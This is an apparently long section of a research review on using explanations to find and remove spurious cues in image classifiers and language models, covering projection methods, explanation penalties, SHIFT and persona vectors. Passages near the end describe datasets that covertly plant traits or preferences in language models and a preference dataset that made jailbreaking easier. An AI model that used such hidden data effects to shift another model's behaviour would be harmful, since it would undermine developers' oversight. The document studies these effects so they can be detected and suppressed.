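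### Projecting the cue out

Projective ClArC applies one formula to the activations $a$ of every image:

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a - z)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average reading $v\cdot a$ in images without the cue. Afterwards, every image has the reading $z$ along $v$, and nothing changes in directions perpendicular to $v$. Anders and colleagues insert this step as an extra layer and leave the existing weights alone.

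In another example invented for this report, the representation has two dimensions, with $a=(3,4)$, $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $z=1$. The reading along the cue's direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is 4 above the clean reference value. The corrected representation is

$$a' = (3,4) - 4\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.6,0.8).$$

If the next layer uses the value along the first axis as its evidence for the task, that evidence falls from 3 to 0.6. The formula gives the same result for every image that produces (3, 4), but whether the change helps or harms depends on the image. If a band-aid added 4 units along $v$, then (0.6, 0.8) is what the network would have computed without it. If there is no band-aid and the lesion itself produced (3, 4), the projection has removed four fifths of the useful evidence.

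The damage occurs because the cue's direction overlaps with the task's. If $v$ were $(0,1)$, the same representation would become $(3,1)$, and the task reading would stay at 3. The method assumes that everything other than the cue lies in directions perpendicular to $v$.

For the band-aids in ISIC 2019, Anders and colleagues added the estimated direction to the activations of every image. At a late layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the average probability of a benign mole, the diagnosis associated with band-aids, from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection restored the probability of the correct diagnosis to about 0.96. Much of this recovery is a mathematical consequence of the method, because projection removes anything added along the same direction. Heat maps give better evidence that the direction represents band-aids, because relevance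 decreased on the band-aids and increased on the moles. The probabilities also come from training images, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform on new patients.

Projection had mixed results on Adience, where the network used shirt collars to label faces as male. At the late layer, it corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the right answers on men and 0.9% of those on women into errors. Since the network was already right 94% of the time, the new errors outnumbered the corrected ones.

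Anders and colleagues say that projection suppresses a cue without making the network unlearn it. They don't expect the network to generalise better, because its weights can't adapt to use other evidence. They think projection is useful partly for estimating how well a network would do without the cue.

### Correcting only some images

If projection harms images that don't contain the cue, one remedy is to leave those images uncorrected. Bareeva and colleagues call this reactive correction. The network first processes an image as usual. A condition then determines which cues, if any, to remove, and the later layers process the corrected representation. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class linked to the cue, that a detector has found the cue, or both. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, correcting only when the cue contributed to the prediction or when an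 expert decides it's necessary.

They first showed that cue directions overlap with legitimate features. In one experiment, they added a green box to a third of the training drawings of one bird species and relabelled those drawings as a second species. Ordinary drawings of the second species then gave high readings along the direction for the box. In skin photographs, pale skin and white patches also gave high readings along the direction for light reflections.

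In ResNet-18, correcting only drawings with the green box kept accuracy high both on those drawings and on ordinary ones. The uncorrected network classified 98.8% of ordinary drawings correctly but only 12.1% of those with a box. Applying the projection to every drawing raised accuracy on drawings with the box to 100% but lowered it on ordinary drawings to 40.1%. Applying it only when a detector found the box gave 97.0% accuracy on drawings with the box and 97.6% on ordinary ones. Using the predicted class as the condition didn't help, because ordinary drawings of the second species also met it.

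This success did not carry over to VGG-16 or EfficientNet-B0. On drawings with the box, no version of projection raised accuracy above the uncorrected 27.3% for VGG-16 and 6.1% for EfficientNet-B0. Some reactive versions kept these networks' ordinary accuracy at its original level but did not correct the fault.

In a version with ten species and ten background objects as cues, projecting out all ten directions reduced accuracy on clean drawings from 87–93% to 4–11%. Reactive correction kept it between 83% and 93%. But in EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on drawings that contained the background objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5% or less, whether or not the correction was conditional.

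On ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues corrected for band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The first figure in each cell of the table is the accuracy in per cent on images without these cues, and the second is the accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every test image.

| Projection applied | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
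| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| If the predicted class goes with a cue | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| If a detector finds a cue | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| If both hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Unconditional projection did serious harm here. After it, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% on clean images but an F1 score of only 8.5%. A network that gave every image the most common of the eight diagnoses would get the same scores if that diagnosis made up 51.5% of the images, so EfficientNet-B0 had probably stopped distinguishing between diagnoses.

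Using the predicted class as the condition raised accuracy on images with reflections by 8 to 28 percentage points across the three networks. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall in ResNet-18, but it fell by 6.7 points in EfficientNet-B0. Using the detector was safer for clean images but helped much less with reflections, and in ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy on images with them. Bareeva and colleagues say that the conditions are sometimes wrong, so the correction doesn't always run when it should. A detector that measures the cue's direction could also trigger the correction when it shouldn't. In the example above, its reading would be 5 instead of 1 whether a band-aid or the lesion had caused the increase.

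The conditions also can't prevent a loss of accuracy on images that contain the cue. On photographs in which the three cues occur naturally, every version lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 83.9% to about 60%. Some of this loss may be legitimate, since the cues correlate with the diagnosis in those photographs.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues combine the cue's direction with an explanation penalty. Their method, Right Reason ClArC, keeps the layers up to the chosen one fixed and trains the later layers with the extra loss

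$$L = \big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

This is the squared slope of the output $f$ as the representation moves along $v$. Unlike projection, the method leaves the representation intact and allows the later layers to use other evidence.

The penalty can also apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues put a timestamp on half of the ImageNet training pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A network shouldn't use a timestamp to recognise a tench, but similar digits are good evidence for a digital clock. Projecting out the timestamp's direction or adding it to all classes lowered accuracy on classes that depend on such features, while penalising it only for "tench" did not.

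The comparison used four datasets, each with a different cue. In the bone-age data, the cue was higher brightness. In the skin-lesion data, it was a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which people can barely see. In the ImageNet pictures, it was a timestamp. The fourth cue occurred naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where people with collars rarely have blond hair.

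The table shows VGG-16's accuracy in per cent on clean test images and on images with the cue. All the networks had ten rounds of further training, including the uncorrected one and the one that later received the projection.

| Correction | Bone age | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
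| Projection | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Cue added to all classes | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| Penalty along the direction | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

The input-gradient penalty did not reduce the effect of brightness, because a mask for a cue that fills the image also covers the real evidence. Projection removed nearly all of the brightness effect without reducing clean accuracy, but it almost halved accuracy on hair colour. In EfficientNet-B0, projection reduced accuracy on clean skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. A good result with one cue or network therefore does not show that projection will preserve accuracy with another.

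The penalty along the direction gave the highest accuracy on images with the cue in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network, and tied with projection in the other. On clean images, it didn't significantly hurt VGG-16, but EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin lesions and 4.6 on hair colour, although Dreyer and colleagues say that the penalty didn't significantly hurt performance. Even after correction, VGG-16 was 17 points less accurate with the hidden message than without it. These results used the correlation method to estimate the direction. The corrected VGG-16 networks were less accurate on images with the planted cues when the directions came from linear classifiers instead.

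### Labels, access and computing time

None of these corrections requires drawing masks or training a whole network from the start. Only projection, whether unconditional or reactive, avoids further training. It adds little computation when the model runs, although reactive correction must partly reprocess an image when the condition holds. For VGG-16, adding the cue to all classes takes as long as ordinary training over the same number of rounds. The penalty along the direction takes about 20% longer, and the input-gradient penalty about 73% longer.

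These methods require access to the network's internal activations, so someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can't use them. Counterexamples don't require this access. The cue must also correspond at least roughly to a single direction in some layer, and someone has to choose that layer. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and describe the best choice as an open question.

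### Repeating the cycle

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, joined the search for cues, the correction and the re-evaluation into one procedure. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Find a suspicious cue, either from clusters of heat maps or by inspecting the concepts that the network has learned.
2. Label the images that contain it, estimate its direction, and compute a heat map of the reading along that direction. The heat map serves as a mask that shows where the cue is.
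3. Correct the network with an explanation penalty or with ClArC.
4. Cut the cue out of some images, paste it into the test images, and measure the network's accuracy and the share of its attribution that falls on the cue.

The procedure exposed band-aids, rulers and skin markers in ISIC 2019. In hand X-rays, it exposed the letter "L" from the lead markers that radiologists use to indicate the side of the body. The images are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand, so the network could estimate age from the letter's size. Inspecting the learned concepts revealed this cue, but clustering heat maps did not.

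To compare corrections, Pahde and colleagues also planted the words "Clever Hans" in 10% of the training images of melanoma. They then trained only the last layers for ten more rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images and on test images that all contain the words. CDEP, Rieger and colleagues' penalty on contributions, wasn't compatible with EfficientNet-B0.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
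|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 19.1 | 89.5 / 35.6 | 90.8 / 30.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 / 32.4 | 84.8 / 75.7 | 89.8 / 65.9 |
| CDEP | 86.9 / 18.9 | 87.9 / 59.4 | – |
| Projection | 85.4 / 19.1 | 89.1 / 34.4 | 90.5 / 29.8 |
| Cue added to all classes | 88.9 / 21.0 | 88.9 / 45.3 | 87.3 / 79.4 |

Pahde and colleagues report that all methods generally helped, except in VGG-16 with the planted words. But projection didn't raise accuracy on images with the words in any of the three networks, perhaps partly because the direction was estimated with a linear classifier. Even the best correction left VGG-16's accuracy at 32.4%. They suggest that the signal from the words was too strong to correct by changing only the network's last layers.

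The effects on natural band-aids were much smaller. Before correction, the networks were 71.5% to 80.1% accurate on images with a pasted band-aid, and no method raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

They then ran three cycles on VGG-16 with the input-gradient penalty, correcting for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn. They kept each earlier penalty active so the network wouldn't relearn the old cue. The table shows the results before the first cycle and after the third.

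| Cue | Attribution on the cue | Accuracy with the cue pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Skin marker | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% |
| Band-aid | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%, and the researchers found no new cues, though they warn that retraining more of the network might introduce some. Attribution on band-aids and rulers fell by about two thirds, but accuracy on images with these cues rose by only about 3 points and stayed well below accuracy on the original images. Pasted objects that cover the lesion may explain part of this gap.

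The training masks, the pasted cues and the attribution scores all depend on the same estimate of where the cue is. If that estimate misses the edge of a band-aid, the penalty doesn't cover the edge and the altered test images don't contain it, so the network could keep using the edge unnoticed. Photographs of malignant lesions with real band-aids would test this independently.

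## How are explanations used to correct language models?

Text is already divided into words, so annotators can highlight the ones that justify a label instead of outlining a region, as they must in a photograph. A language model reads the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token gets its own attribution. An explanation penalty uses the annotators' highlights as the feedback mask.

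*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes such penalties as the dominant way to learn from highlights, but found almost no studies that compare them with other methods. It also points out that a highlight shows only which words matter. In one of its examples, the first sentence describes a child as blond and the second describes the same child as having brown hair. Highlighting "blond" and "brown hair" does not show why the sentences conflict, but a written explanation can. Some methods use a parser to turn written explanations into rules that label new texts.

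### Testing on unfamiliar text

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, studied whether aligning attributions with highlights helps a model on text unlike its training data. They trained a language model called BigBird to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. They also trained it on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from the HILDIF experiment. They then ran three kinds of test:

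- **Unseen datasets** keep the task but change the source. The film-review model had to classify reviews of products and restaurants, as well as much longer film reviews.
- **Contrast sets** contain test examples with small edits that change the meaning, such as "one dog" to "three dogs". The main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of examples for which the model gets the original and every edited version right.
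- **Functional tests** use artificial sentences built from templates, each designed to check one ability, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors.

Three methods produced the attributions. Input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. Attention weights measure how strongly the model's final layer draws on each token. The third method trains an extractor to produce the scores. These methods were combined with six measures of disagreement between attributions and highlights. The strictest measures push each score towards 1 or 0, while the loosest only requires highlighted words to score above the others.

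The table shows percentage accuracy on four kinds of review and contrast consistency on edited film reviews. All the aligned models use mean absolute error, the average difference between attribution and highlight.

| Training | Short film reviews | Products | Restaurants | Long film reviews | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Attention, all highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
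| Input × gradient, all highlights | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Input × gradient, word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| Input × gradient, 5% of highlights, selected | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 81.6 |
| Input × gradient, 50% of highlights, random | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 72.6 |

Alignment made almost no difference on the familiar reviews in the first column, so an ordinary test would have missed any benefit. Joshi and colleagues call many of the gains on unseen datasets significant. But with three training runs per model, the printed averages and standard deviations don't support this for any of the three unseen review datasets, at least on the t-test the paper describes. The unaligned model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, more than any gain in that column.

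The gains on inference are more reliable. With input × gradient, the F1 score on an unseen dataset rose from 46.2% to between 46.6% and 55.3%, depending on the measure of disagreement, and the larger gains pass the test. Contrast consistency, the share of examples for which the model got every version right, hardly changed. With mean absolute error, accuracy on the edited sentence pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%, so the model was still poor at noticing when a small edit changed the answer.

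On the functional tests, input × gradient lowered the average failure rate on both tasks. Attention had mixed results, and the learned extractor raised the failure rate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the extractor did badly because they hadn't trained it to be faithful. An extractor that learns only to match the highlights can satisfy the penalty while the classifier keeps using other words.

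*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains a classifier together with an extractor that selects the most important words. Both models train on losses that are low when the classifier can answer from those words alone and does worse without them. The paper reports improvements of 11% and 3% over earlier methods on two datasets. The score combines accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness, so it doesn't measure how much less the classifier relies on spurious cues.

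### How much highlighting is worth paying for

Word lists are the easiest source of highlights. Joshi and colleagues took two published dictionaries of emotional words and marked those words wherever they appeared in the training reviews. On the unseen and edited reviews, these highlights worked about as well as highlights made for each review. On the functional tests, only one of the models trained with word lists had a lower average failure rate than the unaligned model. A list can mark "good" as important, but it doesn't mark the "not" that reverses it unless "not" is also on the list.

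They also tried highlights for only part of the training set. The best selection rule chose reviews in which even the unaligned model's strongest attributions were weak. When 5% of the reviews were highlighted this way, accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5%, but it fell to 93.5% when 50% were highlighted. There is no obvious reason why more highlights should make the model worse, so the smallest set's result may be partly due to chance. On the functional tests, no partial set of highlights improved on the unaligned model.

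The value of highlights also depends on what else annotators could do with the time. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on 200 short reviews. Choosing a label took 141 seconds on average, highlighting the evidence for a given label took 110, and doing both took 263. They then started with 1,000 labelled reviews and added as many new labels or highlights as workers could produce in a fixed time.

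Highlighting 16 reviews took half an hour and improved accuracy on the unseen datasets about as much as labelling 615 reviews, which took 24 hours. This comparison overstates the advantage of highlighting, because small batches of new labels lowered accuracy. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the new workers labelled reviews differently from the original annotators. After 48 hours, labelling did better on the edited reviews, with a contrast consistency of 77.1%, compared with 73.4% for highlighting and 71.8% for no extra annotation.

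### Penalising words that name a group

A classifier for hate speech may treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, penalise the average attribution on words that name a race, gender or religion. They identify these words with a fixed vocabulary, so nobody has to mark individual comments. The researchers left out comments with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

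They measured fairness in two ways. Individual unfairness is the change in the model's confidence when the comment refers to a different group:

$$\text{IU}(x)=\Big|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\ne g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the original comment and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment about group $g'$. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic. If the same comment gets 40% when it is about Christians and 60% when it is about Jews, the average for the other groups is 50% and the individual unfairness is 20 percentage points. Group unfairness instead compares error rates, and with two groups it is the difference between their rates.

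Conventional methods often improve one measure while worsening another. The table shows results for BERT on comments about Black and white people. A false positive is a harmless comment marked as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment that the classifier misses. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Individual unfairness |
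|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 79.3 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Copies with the group swapped | 76.8 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention spread over more words | 79.2 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |

The swapped copies are counterexamples to the link between group and label. They almost eliminate the effect of swapping, but they also nearly double the gap in missed hate speech.

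The explanation penalties reduced the gap in missed hate speech for race, gender and religion, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. They also lowered individual unfairness for race, the accuracy gap for gender and all three group gaps for religion. On scores that combine accuracy and fairness, they almost always matched or beat both the uncorrected model and the conventional methods. Attention and a version of input × gradient that ignores the direction of each word's effect gave the most consistent results. Combining a penalty with a conventional method worked better than either alone.

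These results depend on how Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues chose the penalty weight. They used validation data to choose it separately for each fairness measure, so the best results on two measures may come from different models. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues tuned for accuracy alone and found that reducing reliance on sensitive features could make models less accurate and less fair. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues attribute the different outcome to their tuning. A developer who wants to repeat their method therefore needs validation comments with known groups as well as the vocabulary.

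Explanations also helped find individual biased predictions. The researchers took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, and split them in half by the size of the gradient on group words. Individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 in the other half. When they asked the same model which predictions relied on bias, it flagged only 86, and these were less unfair on average than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, whose unfairness averaged 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

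However, swapping the groups mentioned in a few hundred validation comments ranked models by fairness more reliably than explanations did, and usually took less computation.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A list of group words can only address a cue that someone has already named. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT that lets a person look for cues among the features a classifier uses internally. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations $x$ as a sum of many directions:

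$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present. For any given text, most of these values are zero. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
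2. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and the words whose probability it affects most, and decide whether it belongs to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on biographies, using a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Deleting or relabelling examples could not have broken this link. The method identified 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

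The table shows percentage accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
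| The same, with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The corrected classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although it was trained without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Choosing the features by human judgement also gave better results for the worst group than choosing them with gender labels. The same approach failed with individual neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

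SHIFT resembles the projections used on image classifiers, but a projection affects almost every input, while setting a feature to zero affects only the texts in which that feature is active. This may be one reason removing 55 features did so little damage.

The test was still favourable to the method. The method doesn't require knowing the cue, but the researchers who judged the features had created the link with gender themselves. Gender is also easy to recognise in biographies, which are full of pronouns. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect a cue hidden in that remainder. Training autoencoders for a much larger model is also expensive.

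### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Developers of chat models often want to stop fine-tuning from teaching an unwanted trait. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do this by removing a concept's representation inside the model during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) use persona vectors, concept directions for personality traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that computing one takes only a written description of the trait. Developers use the description to produce one group of responses with the trait and one without it, and the vector is the difference between the groups' average activations. Subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model is running suppresses the trait.

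Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place both methods in a common framework. They consider preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal result of training with reward $r$ is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

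where $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Part of the reward may come from a trait that merely happens to be common in the preferred responses, such as flattery. If a score $s(x,y)$ measures that trait, developers can train with $r - \lambda s$ instead.

In an example invented for this report, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which have rewards of 2 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. After training, the first answer is $e^{2-1}\approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second. If flattery accounts for 1.5 of the first answer's reward, subtracting that amount leaves 0.5, and the second answer becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the first.

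Developers can get a similar effect without touching the reward:

- They can push the model's activations towards the trait during training. The model then already shows the trait, so training has no reason to strengthen it, and the push stops once training ends.
- They can add a prompt that asks for the trait during training and leave it out afterwards.
- They can score the training data for the trait, for instance by projecting activations onto a persona vector, and remove or give less weight to high-scoring examples or individual tokens.

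Bhalla and colleagues tested all four approaches on Llama-3.1-8B. They planted one of five traits, such as overconfidence or formality, by altering 5% of the data at each of two stages of training, which was enough to make the model show the trait. Each approach substantially reduced the trait, although removing tokens was less reliable for traits that affect the whole style of a response. The researchers knew which trait they had planted and built a separate dataset to find its direction, so the test shows that these methods can suppress a known trait.

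They also want developers to discover unwanted traits before training, so they use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that occur more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. When they applied this analysis to Dolci, a public preference dataset, they found that training on it made it easier for prompts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking).

Such a tool has to beat the baseline of having a person or another language model read the response pairs and list the differences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, on the related task of explaining a model's behaviour, tools based on activations did no better than reading the transcript.

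### Predicting what a dataset will teach

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes one successful case of filtering data before training. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological hazards from the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire that knowledge. Such a filter relies on recognising the unwanted content, but some datasets change a model's behaviour without containing any. For example, a dataset of number sequences can give a model a preference for a particular animal.

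In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict such changes before fine-tuning. They run each training text through the original model, record the activations at the last token and average them over the dataset. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and treat its answers as a forecast.

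The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favoured item. Each row is a different dataset, from which the researchers had removed all visible references to the item.

| Item | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

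Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected any of these biases. The new method predicted the right direction for three of the four, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas a developer would have to choose one without knowing the outcome. The review warns that nearly all evidence linking a model's internals to its behaviour is retrospective, and that warning signs need testing on outcomes nobody has seen yet.

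The forecasts were worse at comparing datasets by risk. Fine-tuning on each of four datasets raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to between 41.9% and 47.9%. The two code datasets caused the largest increases but had the lowest forecasts. A developer who picked the dataset with the lowest forecast would have chosen the insecure code, which led to 45.4% unsafe answers, instead of the safest dataset, which led to 41.9%.

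The method takes about 450 seconds of computation for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. Four training texts were enough to predict a rise for Reagan, but every text in that dataset carried the bias. Wang, Xu and colleagues have not yet tested mixtures of biased and ordinary texts, or tried to identify which texts a developer should remove.

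## Does a better-looking explanation mean that the model has changed?

Explanations often improve more than behaviour does, as they did when Pahde and colleagues corrected a skin-lesion network's reliance on band-aids. An explanation penalty directly trains a network to produce better explanations, so an improvement may mean that the network now uses other evidence, or that little has changed except its explanations.

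### Four measurements

Accuracy on a shifted test doesn't show what evidence a model uses, and it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the cue.

To measure reliance on the cue, researchers change the cue and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did by adding hospital tags to clean X-rays. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show the model each kind of evidence alone and compute

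$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{cue}},$$

where $A_{\text{object}}$ is its accuracy on images of the object against a neutral background and $A_{\text{cue}}$ is its accuracy on images that contain only the cue.

Plausibility measures how well an explanation matches a mask of the evidence the model should use. Dembinsky and colleagues mainly measure it as the share of absolute attribution that falls inside the mask. Rao and colleagues' EPG score is similar but counts only positive attribution.

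Measures of faithfulness remove parts of the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation predicts. Dembinsky and colleagues remove pixels in 20 steps, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. Their score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3 .$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after $i$ steps of removing the top-ranked pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. $L_i$ is defined the same way for the bottom-ranked pixels. The score is high if removing top-ranked pixels changes the answer quickly and removing bottom-ranked pixels changes it slowly. Early steps count most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17. A heat map that correctly shows a model's reliance on a watermark gets a high score, so a faithful heat map doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses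 the right evidence.

The earlier linear model, with a true feature $x_1=y$ and a cue $x_2=3y$, shows how these measures can diverge. Its score in the direction of the label is always 1 on the training data. The table shows how much that score falls when each feature is set to zero.

| Penalty weight | Gradient on the true feature | Loss without the true feature | Loss without the cue | Accuracy with a random cue |
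|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 100% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5 makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful, without changing accuracy. With no penalty, the gradient correctly ranks the cue above the true feature. At a weight of 5, the gradient ranks the true feature first, even though removing the cue still harms performance more than removing the true feature does.

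Testing each feature alone also has a weakness, because it shows that a model can use the cue but not whether the cue outweighs the true feature when the two conflict. If the true feature is zero, any positive weight on the cue is enough for the model to get every label right, as it does in all three rows.

### Clothing on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues applied all four measures to the same networks. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to recognise ten kinds of garment. The cue was a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of photograph in the background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and in 10% of the shifted test images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The networks were a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

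They tested versions of the four terms in Ying and colleagues' VisFIS method, first separately and then together. Two add altered training images that show either the garment alone on a neutral background or the picture with the garment covered. The other two are attribution terms, which constrain the network's input gradients.

Without correction, stronger cues raised accuracy on the ordinary test and lowered it on the shifted test, so the networks had learned to use the cues. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two attribution terms raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. Attribution and accuracy are on different scales, so their gains needn't match, but someone who saw only the attributions would have picked the less effective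 methods.

The gains were largest for strong cues, and no method helped noticeably when the training data had no cue. Many gains on the shifted test came with a loss on the ordinary test, where the cue still helps. Training the network to be uncertain without the garment rarely improved accuracy. The separate gains from the four terms did not add up when all four were combined, but Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each term alone, which may have put the combination at a disadvantage.

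Reliance mostly changed along with accuracy. At every strength of the square cue, the uncorrected ResNet18 did better with the square alone than with the garment alone. Training on the garment alone most consistently shifted reliance towards the garment, for both squares and strongly correlated backgrounds.

The researchers measured plausibility with six explainers: input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME, occlusion and SHAP. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes. SHAP estimates each part's contribution by hiding many combinations of parts. The attribution terms constrained input gradients during training, but they also improved the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are built from gradients too. Their effects on the maps from LIME, occlusion and SHAP were weaker and less consistent.

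The tint was the hardest cue to correct because it also covers the garment. An image of the garment alone still shows a tinted garment with its usual label, so the network can keep using the tint. A penalty on attribution outside the garment doesn't prevent this either, because the network can detect the tint on the garment itself. The heat map then highlights the garment, just as it would if the network recognised the garment's shape.

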